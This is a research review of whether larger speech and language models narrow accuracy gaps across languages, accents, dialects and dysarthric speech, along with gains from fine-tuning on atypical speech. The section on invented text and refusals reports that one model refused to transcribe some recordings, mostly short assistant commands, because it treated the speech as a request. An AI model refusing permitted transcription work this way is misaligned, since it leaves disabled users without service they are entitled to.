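The spread shrank in the first two families and grew in the other three, while the relative gap grew in all five. Almeida and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to each family's training data, but the level of the scores probably matters too, since very weak and very strong models both have little room for a spread. The three families whose spread grew started near the bottom and ended no higher than 52%, while the two whose spread shrank ended above 70%. All five could be at different points in the pattern described earlier, in which gaps widen and then narrow.

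Average scores don't fully explain the gaps between languages, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 63% but scored 85% in English and 48% in Italian, a much wider spread than other models with similar averages. But English was the largest Qwen2.5 model's worst language, at 25%, compared with 48% in Portuguese.

GPT-5 had the best average, 91%, with scores ranging from 87% in Portuguese to 93% in Spanish. Almeida and colleagues take differences of this size as a sign that the problem remains unsolved. But with 170 requests per language, a model this accurate would typically show a spread of about six points by chance alone. All six languages have a great deal of text online, so the results are weak evidence of how well models work for speakers of languages with less.

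### Accents and how models treat the speaker

A speech model can recognize every word and still give some speakers worse answers. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a language model judged the answers that several speech models gave to people with different accents. Accent made no significant difference across 2,880 helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. But when the judge had to choose between two answers, those given to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. The answers were equally polite, with 88% of comparisons on respectfulness ending in a tie.

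The score gap between the best- and worst-served accents was 0.59 points for LFM2-Audio but 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best answers overall. Because the two models come from different developers, comparing them can't establish whether size made the difference.

Models may also be biased against dialect speakers. AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) describes a study by researchers in Mainz, Hamburg and Washington, who found that GPT-5, Llama and every other model they tested rated dialect speakers less favorably than speakers of Standard German. Lower word error rates would not necessarily remove this bias, because it affects how models rate people rather than how accurately they recognize speech.

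A local accent can improve a model's accuracy. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) asked Qwen and Gemini questions about particular countries in synthetic speech, once with a standard English accent and once with that country's accent. Qwen's accuracy was 2.8% higher with the Indonesian accent and 3.6% higher with the Japanese accent. The proposed explanation is that the accent helps the model identify which country the question is about, because training data pair accented English with local names and places.

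### A hundred billion pictures

The best argument for scale is that a larger data collection contains more examples of rare things, even if their share stays the same. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models of three sizes (base, large and huge) trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion examples. One test is ImageNet. In another, the model sees ten labeled examples and then has to identify where a household photograph from the Dollar Street collection comes from.

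These are the results after each model had processed 100 billion examples in total, with repeats where the collection was smaller:

| Model | ImageNet, 10 billion different examples | ImageNet, 100 billion | Dollar Street, 10 billion | Dollar Street, 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.6% | 61.0% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Large | 70.3% | 71.5% | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| Huge | 74.4% | 75.1% | 40.9% | 46.3% |

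The tenfold larger collection added about one point or less on ImageNet, but four to six points on Dollar Street. A developer who judged the extra data by ImageNet alone would have seen little reason to collect it. With the largest collection, going from the base model to the huge one added 14 points on ImageNet and 18 on Dollar Street.

It is less clear that the variety of the data caused the improvement on Dollar Street. The huge model trained on the larger collection already led by 5.8 points after 3 billion examples, before any examples from either collection had been repeated, so greater variety can't explain that early lead. The two collections may differ in their mix of pictures, or the test may be noisy.

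Recognizing the stove in a photograph of a Nigerian kitchen is also a different task from knowing that the kitchen is Nigerian. Richards and colleagues measured object recognition and found the less hopeful pattern described earlier, in which the gap between European and African homes widened as models improved on ImageNet. They also calculated that gains on ImageNet brought 2.5 times as much progress on other standard tests as on the photographs from around the world. The two studies are compatible because more data can teach a model a great deal about homes in poorer countries while recognition still improves faster for homes in richer ones, and the newer figures are not split by region.

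### Why a new product generation is not a test of scale

In the 2024 experiments, the gap for OpenAI's models fell from 11.6 points with GPT-4o to 2.6 with o1. Reasoning may explain the drop better than scale. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step closed more than half of its gap without any change to the model. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the contribution of scale is unclear.

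Gaps can also change between models of the same size. From the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to that of the newer Llama 3.1, the gap for African American English fell from 7.2 points to 4.9 with step-by-step reasoning, but barely changed without it. The xLAM-2 models are Qwen2.5 models with extra training in using software tools. At 32 billion parameters, that training cut the average ticket-buying score from 33% to 26% and the spread between languages from 18 points to 10. The spread narrowed because the model got worse, mostly in the languages where it had done best.

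The age of the test questions can also distort the measured gap. Several of the standard English questions that Lin and colleagues used had been public since 2021, so a newer model may have been trained on them and their answers. If it memorized the original wording but not the dialect rewrite, it will do better in standard English for a reason unrelated to dialect. The gap would then look wider in newer models even if they understood the dialect just as well as older ones.

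Open model families with published sizes allow a fairer comparison, but developers often train the small versions differently, for example on text generated by the large ones. Held and colleagues avoided this problem by training a matched series of models, but those models were small. Only the companies that build models the size of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus can run such a comparison at that scale.

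## Dysarthric speech and the size of speech recognition models

A larger speech recognition model usually makes fewer errors on dysarthric speech than a smaller one of the same design. But in the few comparisons where the relative change can be calculated, errors fell by a smaller percentage for the people who are hardest to understand, so the relative gap grew. Between models of different designs, size does not reliably predict accuracy.

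### Twenty-five models on the same recordings

Moure and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested 25 openly available models, without adapting them, on 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, a large American collection of atypical speech. The speakers were 437 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

Seven of the models are dedicated recognizers, which only turn speech into text. The other 18 are audio-language models, which accept written instructions along with a recording. Five of those reason in writing before they answer. These are some of the results:

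| Rank | Model | Type | Parameters | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-ASR | Dedicated | 1.7 billion | 13.4% |
| 2 | Qwen3-Omni | Audio-language | 30 billion | 13.8% |
| 3 | Voxtral-Small | Audio-language | 24 billion | 13.9% |
| 4 | Whisper large-v3 | Dedicated | 1.5 billion | 14.4% |
| 6 | Voxtral-Mini | Audio-language | 3 billion | 15.3% |
| 14 | Qwen2-Audio | Audio-language | 7 billion | 20.1% |
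| 17 | Gemma-4-4B | Audio-language | 4 billion | 29.8% |
| 23 | Wav2Vec2 | Dedicated | 0.3 billion | 39.3% |
| 24 | Gemma-4-12B | Audio-language | 12 billion | 41.2% |
| 25 | Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio-language | 8 billion | 49.5% |

The four best models are within about one percentage point of each other, although the largest has 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. A line fitted to WER and the logarithm of model size has an R² of 0.02, which means that size accounts for about 2% of the variation between models. (The fit leaves out Audio Flamingo 3, for a reason explained below.)

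Moure and colleagues caution that model type is confounded with size. Dedicated recognizers are small because they lack the large language model that audio-language models are built around, and they are accurate because their developers built them only for speech recognition. Plotting the two types on the same graph could hide a real benefit from size.

Separating the models by type doesn't reveal a clear benefit from size either. Among the dedicated recognizers, the correlation between size and WER is −0.95, but this comes from two old Wav2Vec2 models with 0.3 billion parameters. The other five have between 1.1 and 2 billion, too narrow a range to show a trend. Among the audio-language models that don't reason first, the correlation is only −0.14. Qwen3-Omni's size is also debatable, since it has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time.

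Someone choosing between existing models can conclude that the larger one may well be no better. But this comparison, like the one between chat models in the previous section, doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The paper describes Gemma-4-12B inconsistently. One passage calls its accuracy without clinical information "competitive", but the results tables give it a word error rate (WER) of 41.2%, more than twice the median of 19.1%. Only Audio Flamingo 3 did worse, and only because, without an instruction to transcribe, it wrapped its transcripts in phrases such as "The spoken content of the audio is". With a one-line instruction, its WER fell to 16.2%, which would put it ninth and leave Gemma-4-12B last.

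Gemma-4-12B also differs in design from the 2- and 4-billion-parameter Gemma models. The smaller models first process sound in a separate component, while Gemma-4-12B feeds it directly into the language model. This difference may explain Gemma-4-12B's poor result, so the result is not good evidence that size does harm.

### Error by severity and by condition

Clinicians had rated features of each recording, such as imprecise consonants or a breathy voice, from 1 (normal) to 7. Moure and colleagues averaged the ratings for each recording and rounded the result:

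| Average rating | Recordings | Wav2Vec2 | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal range) | 2,519 | 29.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 35.6% | 12.6% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 71.2% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| 4 | 142 | 77.5% | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 94.6% | 80.5% | 73.6% |

Qwen3-ASR's error rate roughly triples between speakers rated 2 and those rated 3. A speaker rated 3 can expect the best model in the comparison to get more than one word in three wrong.

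Comparing Wav2Vec2 with Qwen3-ASR in the table also gives a rough measure of progress. Error fell by 85% for speech in the normal range and by 38% for speech rated 4. The gap between those two levels shrank from 48 to 43 percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates grew from 2.7 to 10.8. Qwen3-ASR has nearly six times as many parameters, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

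The speaker's diagnosis matters about as much as the choice of model:

| Condition | Speakers | Recordings | Qwen3-ASR | Qwen3-Omni | Voxtral-Small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7,504 | 7.3% | 6.8% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| ALS | 70 | 1,594 | 17.6% | 19.4% | 18.3% | 18.2% |
| Down syndrome | 21 | 358 | 22.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 26.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 1,762 | 33.3% | 36.5% | 34.7% | 34.8% |

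People with Parkinson's disease supplied 67% of the recordings, so their results largely determine the overall ranking. Qwen3-Omni came second because it made the fewest errors for these speakers. For speakers with cerebral palsy, it did worse than both Voxtral-Small and Whisper. If each condition counted equally, Qwen3-ASR's overall word error rate would be 20.2% instead of 13.4%.

This test set has too few recordings of severe dysarthria to support conclusions about it. Only 10 recordings have a rounded rating of 5, and 21 count as severe under a broader grouping in the same paper. With 10 recordings, one transcript going from perfect to completely wrong moves the average by 10 percentage points, which is more than the difference between Whisper and Qwen3-ASR in the bottom row of the severity table.

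The rated recordings are also only about 3% of the collection, and the people who selected them deliberately favored more severe and varied speech. Even so, 86% of the rated recordings have an average rating of 1 or 2. A single clinician rated each recording, so nobody can check how closely two clinicians would have agreed. All the speakers are adults who speak American English, and none of the recordings with full ratings come from people who have had a stroke.

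### Invented text and refusals

WER doesn't distinguish a misheard sentence from one the model made up. To look for invented text, Moure and colleagues counted transcripts with an uncapped WER above 100%. Without a prompt, 2.6% of Voxtral-Small's transcripts exceeded that threshold, compared with 27.9% of Audio Flamingo 3's, mostly because that model added introductory phrases.

The definition is rough because it counts some ordinary mishearings of very short utterances and misses entirely made-up sentences that are fluent and the right length, which are the errors a reader is least likely to notice.

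Moure and colleagues also read transcripts and found that some models repeated the same words in a loop, paraphrased instead of transcribing, or switched to German or Chinese when the speech was badly distorted. Reasoning models sometimes included their reasoning in the transcript.

Other models refused to transcribe. Gemma-4-12B sometimes treated the words in a recording as an instruction and responded, "I cannot fulfill this request". This happened with 2.4% of recordings when the prompt had no clinical information and about 24% when it did. The rate was 52% for short commands meant for a digital assistant, which someone who can't easily use a keyboard or a light switch might depend on.

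Letting Gemma-4-12B reason before answering cut refusals to under 2%, but its word error rate with clinical information was still about 50%. The scoring caps each recording's error at 100%, so a refusal, an endless loop and an empty transcript all count the same.

### Telling the model about the speaker

A listener who knows that someone has ALS can expect slow, nasal speech and try to allow for it. An audio-language model could in principle do the same if its prompt described the speaker. Moure and colleagues tested this by giving ten models the same recordings and changing only the prompt. The simplest prompt just asked for a transcript. Another added the diagnosis and a description of how the condition usually affects speech. The fullest also listed the clinician's ratings for that recording, such as 4 out of 7 for imprecise consonants.

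With the fullest prompt, WER changed by less than one percentage point for four of the models, including Qwen3-Omni, and rose for five others. Voxtral-Small went from 13.9% to 18.9%, mainly because it added words nobody had said. Gemma-4-4B in reasoning mode went from 30.2% to 50.4%, mainly because it left words out. Audio Flamingo 3 improved greatly over its unprompted result, but all of the improvement came from the plain instruction to transcribe.

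To find out why the extra information did harm, the researchers replaced it with other text of about the same length:

| Content of the prompt | Voxtral-Small | Gemma-4-2B |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical information | 13.9% | 30.2% |
| The speaker's clinical profile | 18.9% | 37.2% |
| A profile from someone with a different condition | 19.0% | 38.3% |
| Unrelated text | 17.0% | 36.1% |
| Generic transcription instructions | 15.3% | 30.2% |

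A wrong profile hurt recognition about as much as the right one, and unrelated text had most of the same effect. Generic instructions did little or no harm. The two models were therefore reacting mainly to the presence of text that wasn't an instruction, and made almost no use of its meaning.

Moure and colleagues suggest that the models had rarely or never seen clinical descriptions paired with transcripts in training. Fine-tuning on prompts with clinical descriptions removed the harm, which supports this explanation. The position of the text may also matter. In exploratory runs with Gemma-4-12B, clinical information did much less harm in the system message, which sets general instructions, than in the user's message.

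With the full profile, Qwen3-Omni's WER fell by 1.9 percentage points for speakers with cerebral palsy but rose by 1.0 for speakers with Parkinson's disease. The Parkinson's group is more than four times as large in this test, so overall WER rose slightly. The researchers ran the wrong-profile test only on the two models in the table, so it isn't clear whether Qwen3-Omni used the information in the profile or just responded to a longer prompt.

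### Commercial systems on TORGO

Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on TORGO, a small collection that researchers have used for years. It includes eight speakers with dysarthria from cerebral palsy or ALS. The tests took place on September 17 and 18, 2025, so they describe services that companies may since have changed or replaced. These are the WERs without any prompt:

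| System | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate system on mild dysarthria. On severe dysarthria, GPT-4o and the Gemini models did worse than the conventional recognizers AssemblyAI and Whisper. A strong language model can predict a missing word from context, but severely dysarthric speech may contain too few recognizable words for this to work. The predictions can also be misleading. When one speaker said "The misguided souls have lost their way", GPT-4o transcribed this as "The soldiers have lost."

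GPT-4o also produced fluent text in another language for 38 of the 284 severe recordings, and GPT-4o Mini did so for 54. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes got stuck in loops. In the worst case, it wrote about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence, an uncapped WER of more than 50,000%. That transcript alone would have added about 68 percentage points to the model's average WER over all 732 recordings. Alsayegh and Masood avoided this by capping each recording's WER at 100%, as Moure and colleagues did.

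The averages for severe dysarthria describe few individual recordings well. Across all eight systems, 10% of the transcripts were perfect and 28% were at the 100% cap. Speakers also differed widely, with an average across systems of 49.3% for one severely affected speaker and 77.5% for another.

Prompting helped some of these systems, but as in the larger study, instructions about the task mattered more than information about the speaker. A prompt that described the speech as dysarthric and asked for an exact English transcript lowered GPT-4o's WER on severe speech from 60.1% to 52.9%. A short request for an exact English transcript, with no mention of dysarthria, lowered it to 54.5%. For GPT-4o Mini, the two prompts lowered WER from 66.0% to 55.3% and 55.5%, respectively. Most of the benefit probably came from keeping the models in English, since either prompt greatly reduced the number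 of transcripts in other languages. The Gemini models rarely switched languages, and prompts didn't consistently help them.

TORGO has more severe speech than the test set used by Moure and colleagues, but that speech comes from only four people. The mild and moderate groups have two speakers each. Alsayegh and Masood cut the collection from 3,154 recordings to 732, mostly by excluding recordings of fewer than three words, so their results don't cover one-word commands such as "stop".

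### One model family at several sizes

Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recognizer, comes in five main sizes, so it allows a cleaner test of the effect of size. *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice* (Giaimis, Katkov and colleagues, 2026) tests four of them on 22 minutes of speech from an Italian woman with a voice disorder. *AS-ASR* (2025) compares five on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that can make speech halting or incomplete.

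| Whisper size | Parameters | Voice disorder (one speaker) | Aphasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 68.8% | 78.7% |
| Base | 74 million | 46.2% | 88.6% |
| Small | 244 million | 23.2% | 68.6% |
| Medium | 769 million | 12.2% | 67.7% |
| Large | 1.55 billion | | 62.2% |

Going from the smallest model to the medium one removed 82% of the errors for the Italian speaker. For the speakers with aphasia, even the largest model removed only 21% of the smallest model's errors, and the second-smallest did worse than the smallest. The difference might reflect the disorders. But the smallest Whisper models may also be poor at Italian in general, in which case part of the Italian speaker's improvement came from better recognition of the language, regardless of her voice.

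Evidence on dysarthric speech supports the same conclusion but covers fewer sizes. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a medium model did best in earlier tests of the tiny to medium models on TORGO and UASpeech, another collection of dysarthric speech. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025), Whisper medium still outperformed Whisper small after fine-tuning on dysarthric speech, with a WER of 28.4% in its best setup, compared with 32.6% for Whisper small.

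None of these results include typical speakers at each model size, so they can't show whether a gap narrowed. No published study seems to test every Whisper size on both dysarthric and typical speech. *Training Data Augmentation for Dysarthric Automatic Speech Recognition by Text-to-Dysarthric-Speech Synthesis* (Leung, Cross and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It tested Whisper medium and large, before any adaptation, on all eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria and on the collection's seven typical speakers, whom its creators matched to them by age and gender.

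The larger model slightly narrows the absolute gap, from 71.2 to 70.6 percentage points, when errors are averaged with every word counting equally, but widens it from 73.3 to 80.9 points when every speaker counts equally. The relative gap grows either way.

| Severity | Speakers | Whisper medium | Whisper large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Moderate | 1 | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| Moderate to severe | 1 | 168.8% | 187.7% |
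| Severe | 4 | 123.4% | 126.2% |

The moderately affected speaker benefited most from the larger model, but results got worse for the five people with more severe dysarthria. The two mildly affected speakers had a lower word error rate than the average typical speaker with both models, so they had no gap to close.

Leung and colleagues didn't cap the error for each recording, so a few runaway transcripts could account for the increases at the bottom of the table. Their figures are also much higher than the 52.9% that Alsayegh and Masood report for Whisper large-v3 on the same four severely affected speakers, because Alsayegh and Masood capped errors and left out the shortest recordings. They may also have used a different version of the model.

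*Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) covers a wider range of model sizes, but for children's speech. It tests Whisper and OWLS, a family of speech models with 0.25 to 9 billion parameters. Error rates fell as models grew to about a billion parameters, then leveled off or rose. Whisper medium did better than Whisper large for children aged 4 to 7, and the two did about equally well for those aged 8 to 10. Young children's speech differs from that of adults with dysarthria, but both are hard to recognize for models trained mostly on other people's speech.

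Other pairs of models from the same family allow rougher comparisons. In this table, every row goes from the smaller model to the larger one, and the gaps follow from the published error rates:

| Models | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, 0.76 to 1.54 billion, words count equally | Typical speakers, 13.7% to 11.9% | Dysarthria, 84.9% to 82.5% | 71.2 to 70.6 points | 6.2 to 6.9 |
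| Same models, speakers count equally | Typical speakers, 17.9% to 12.3% | Dysarthria, 91.2% to 93.2% | 73.3 to 80.9 points | 5.1 to 7.6 |
| Whisper, 0.77 to 1.55 billion | Ages 8 to 10, 13.5% to 13.4% | Ages 4 to 7, 39.1% to 43.9% | 25.6 to 30.5 points | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Voxtral, 3 to 24 billion | Parkinson's disease, 8.7% to 7.5% | Cerebral palsy, 36.6% to 34.7% | 27.9 to 27.2 points | 4.2 to 4.6 |
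| Gemma 4, 2 to 4 billion | Parkinson's disease, 21.6% to 21.1% | Cerebral palsy, 55.0% to 55.3% | 33.4 to 34.2 points | 2.5 to 2.6 |
| GPT-4o, Mini to full | Mild dysarthria, 1.4% to 0.9% | Severe dysarthria, 66.0% to 60.1% | 64.6 to 59.2 points | 47 to 69 |
| Gemini 2.5, Flash to Pro | Mild dysarthria, 7.6% to 2.3% | Severe dysarthria, 68.8% to 65.7% | 61.3 to 63.4 points | 9 to 28 |

The relative gap grew in every row, while the absolute gap shrank in three and grew in four. Only the first two rows compare people with dysarthria to typical speakers, and both use the same recordings. The other rows compare two atypical groups or two age groups, and some of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI and Google haven't published the sizes of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so the last two rows assume that the cheaper model is the smaller one.

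The Voxtral pair has the largest known difference in size. An eightfold increase in parameters lowered error for all four conditions, but by 14% for Parkinson's disease and only 5% for cerebral palsy. In the GPT-4o pair, the larger model's lead on severe dysarthria shrank from 5.9 percentage points to about one with the short prompt that kept both models in English, so most of that lead did not come from recognizing the speech better.

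## Adding recordings from people with atypical speech

Training on recordings of people with speech disorders has reduced errors for these speakers much more than making models larger has. In a 2025 competition, teams fine-tuned existing recognizers on several hundred hours of atypical speech. The winner cut the word error rate (WER) on the final test from 17.82% to 8.11% with a smaller model than the baseline. People who are hard to understand also benefit, but recognizers still make far more errors on their speech than on other people's.

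### The Speech Accessibility Project

The recordings come from the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, led by engineering professor Mark Hasegawa-Johnson. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund it, according to IPM Newsroom's *U of I project aims to make voice technology more accessible*. The participants have Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, or have had a stroke. They read sentences, give short commands and answer questions.

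From 2008 to 2023, the largest public English collection of atypical speech suitable for training had only 22 hours of recordings from 16 people, as Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) note in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*. Over those years, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and five for typical speech. Recognition improved for both groups, but the relative gap between them grew by about two thirds.

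The Speech Accessibility Project began by recording people with Parkinson's disease. Speech Technology's *Speech Accessibility Project to Share Recordings and Data* describes an early release with recordings from 211 people. In the project's first published study, a recognizer trained on 151 hours of speech from people with Parkinson's transcribed new recordings 30% more accurately than one without that training, according to the project's *Automatic speech recognition learned to understand people with Parkinson's disease* (2024).

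The Speech Accessibility Project's April 2024 release had about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people and covered all five conditions. About 2,000 people had submitted recordings by September 2025. By spring 2026, researchers could request 1,090 hours from about 1,130 people, and about 65 organizations were using the data, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project*. The project also plans to recruit people who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing. State privacy laws prevent it from recruiting in Texas, Washington and its home state of Illinois.

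In January 2025, the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) announced that Microsoft had also used the data to make its commercial Azure speech service 18% to 60% more accurate on atypical speech, depending on the speaker's disability.

### The 2025 challenge

Zheng and colleagues used the April 2024 release for a competition. Teams received recordings from 424 people to develop their systems, and the organizers kept recordings from the other 100 for two hidden tests. They also removed from the tests any sentence that appeared in the training data, so a system had to handle both new speakers and new sentences.

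The baseline was Whisper large-v2 without fine-tuning, which had a WER of 14.97% on the first test and 17.82% on the second. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, 12 beat it on WER. The winners, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, reached about 6% on the first test and 8.11% on the second. These are some of the results on the second test:

| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on atypical speech | WER |
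|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 74 million | No | 31.1% |
| Whisper large-v2 (baseline) | 1.55 billion | No | 17.8% |
| Parakeet (fifth place) | 0.6 billion | Yes | 11.6% |
| Whisper large-v2 (third place) | 1.55 billion | Yes | 10.5% |
| Parakeet (first place) | 1.1 billion | Yes | 8.1% |

Going from Whisper base to large-v2 multiplies the number of parameters by 21 and removes 43% of the errors. The third-place team fine-tuned large-v2 without changing its size and removed 41% of the remaining errors. The team also filtered out invented text, so the training data may not account for all of that reduction. The winning model has 29% fewer parameters than the baseline and made 54% fewer errors.

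Parakeet, a public speech recognizer from Nvidia, was probably not much better than Whisper before fine-tuning. When Moure and colleagues tested both on other recordings from the same project, without fine-tuning either, the 1.1-billion-parameter Parakeet had a word error rate of 15.9% and Whisper large-v3 had 14.4%.

The winning team used forced alignment, which matches a known transcript to the audio, to cut long recordings into sentences. It then fine-tuned Parakeet on those sentences and averaged the parameters of several checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. The resulting single model takes no more computation to run than the original. Kaito Takahashi, who led the team, told the Speech Accessibility Project that it had "only tested a simple approach" so far.

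Even with access to the data, ten of the 22 teams failed to beat the baseline's WER, although some of them beat its semantic score, which estimates how much of the meaning a transcript preserves. For example, one system transcribed "how do you spell exercise" as "how do you feel exercise", which has one wrong word and a semantic score of 42%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which has twice the WER but a semantic score of 90%. The winning team beat the baseline on both measures, raising the average semantic score from 75.85% to 88.44%.

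### The second challenge

People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the audio in the 2025 challenge, because the Speech Accessibility Project made most of the recordings while it was recruiting only them. The project describes the data for its second challenge, in 2026, as larger and better balanced between conditions. Of the 193 people in the new hidden tests, 13 have Parkinson's disease, 66 have ALS, and 58 have cerebral palsy.

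The second challenge has one track for systems that transcribe finished recordings and another for live transcription, where speed also matters. Its main measure is the character error rate (CER), which is like WER but counts letters instead of words. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, chose the challenge as one of 16 for its 2026 competition program, according to the Speech Accessibility Project.

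Only partial results are available from the NeurIPS competition. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* that their company's best entry had a character error rate of 7.81% on the first hidden test, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline. Its word error rate was 11.69%, compared with 21.53% for the baseline. The organizers had not released results for the second test when the paper appeared in November.

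Nguyen and colleagues started from the same Parakeet model as the 2025 winners and had far more training data, about 950 hours from over 1,100 people. The new test has many more people from groups whose speech is hard to recognize, so the higher WER doesn't mean that progress has reversed. The team's live systems were nearly as accurate, with a CER of about 8%, and ran on ordinary processors. In the fastest ones, the median delays before the first stable word and before the final text added up to less than a second.

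### Fine-tuning a small part of a large model

Moure and colleagues tested whether the same kind of data would help a much larger model, the 24-billion-parameter Voxtral-Small. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original parameters and adds a trainable correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,000-by-4,000 weight matrix, a rank-16 correction uses a 4,000-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,000 one, so training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

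The researchers split the 437 speakers from their comparison of 25 models into five groups. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group, so no model was tested on speakers it had been trained on. Across all the recordings, WER fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. By comparison, the unadapted 24-billion-parameter model's WER was only 1.4 percentage points lower than the 3-billion-parameter version's.

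Fine-tuning Gemma-4-2B with LoRA lowered its word error rate (WER) from 30.2% to 20.4% by training about 3.1 million parameters, or 0.06% of the model. Switching to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma without fine-tuning would have lowered WER by less than half a percentage point. The starting model still matters, because the fine-tuned Gemma made more errors than Voxtral-Mini did without fine-tuning (15.3% WER).

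Moure and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Voxtral-Small on prompts that described the speaker's condition. With the full clinical profile, its WER was 6.6%, not significantly different from that of the version trained on audio alone. A profile from the wrong person worked just as well. On recordings where the audio-only version had a WER above 40%, the clinical profile appeared to lower WER by 11.7 points. But this comparison uses only the recordings on which the audio-only version did worst, so almost any other system of similar quality would look better on them.

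### Who gains within the group

The recordings helped people with every condition. This table compares results before and after fine-tuning in the two studies. Only the percentage reductions are roughly comparable between them, because one study measures words and the other characters:

| Condition | Voxtral-Small, WER | Errors removed | Parakeet, CER | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 7.5% to 3.7% | 51% | 7.5% to 4.8% | 37% |
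| ALS | 18.3% to 5.9% | 68% | 8.6% to 5.0% | 42% |
| Down syndrome | 25.7% to 15.2% | 41% | 14.7% to 7.0% | 52% |
| Cerebral palsy | 34.7% to 18.0% | 48% | 20.4% to 8.5% | 58% |
| Stroke | Not tested | | 20.6% to 8.6% | 58% |

Fine-tuning reduced Voxtral-Small's absolute gap between speakers with cerebral palsy and speakers with Parkinson's disease from 27.2 to 14.3 points, but the relative gap rose slightly, from 4.6 to 4.9. For Parakeet, the absolute gap fell from 12.9 to 3.7 points and the relative gap from 2.7 to 1.8. Fine-tuning helped people with cerebral palsy far more than scaling did, even for Voxtral-Small, where the relative gap didn't shrink. Before fine-tuning, the larger Voxtral model made only 5% fewer errors for them than the smaller one.

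The Parakeet figures come from only 41 people, including four stroke survivors, so the differences between conditions are uncertain. The 2025 challenge offers some evidence that gains differ between conditions. On average, the five best systems made 41% fewer errors than the baseline for speakers with Parkinson's disease and 56% fewer for speakers with ALS, although Parkinson's speech dominated the training data. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the gain for ALS may have been larger because the people with ALS in the test sounded more alike.

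Nguyen and colleagues also sorted 124 new speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech, then compared Parakeet before and after fine-tuning. These are the results for sentences that were not in the training data:

| Whisper's CER for the speaker | Speakers | Parakeet before | Parakeet after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
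| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Fine-tuning removed the largest share of errors for the people who were hardest to understand. Between the top and bottom rows, the absolute gap fell from 49.5 to 28.7 points and the relative gap from about 22 to 16. In the previous section, by contrast, relative gaps grew in every comparison as model size increased. Even after fine-tuning, nearly a third of the characters were wrong for the people in the bottom row. Moure and colleagues also found that errors remained common after fine-tuning, with a WER of 61.6% on the 21 recordings they classed as severe.

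The measured improvement depends heavily on the test sentences. Participants in the project often read the same prompts, so a new speaker may say a sentence that is already in the training data from other speakers. For new speakers, fine-tuning removed 84% of the errors on such sentences, but only 35% on sentences absent from the training data. Moure and colleagues kept training and test speakers separate but do not describe separating the sentences, so their halving of WER may overstate the benefit in open conversation. Sentences from the training data are a fairer test for a fixed set of commands, such as those that control lights at home.

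An average for people with atypical speech can also hide worse results for some of them. Nguyen and colleagues tried several other changes to their system that made no difference overall but worsened results for people with slow or severely affected speech.

### Whether typical speakers lose

Fine-tuning a recognizer only on atypical speech could make it worse for everyone else, because that stage of training doesn't penalize errors on typical speech. The two challenges and the LoRA experiment didn't measure this, because all their test speakers had a condition that affects speech.

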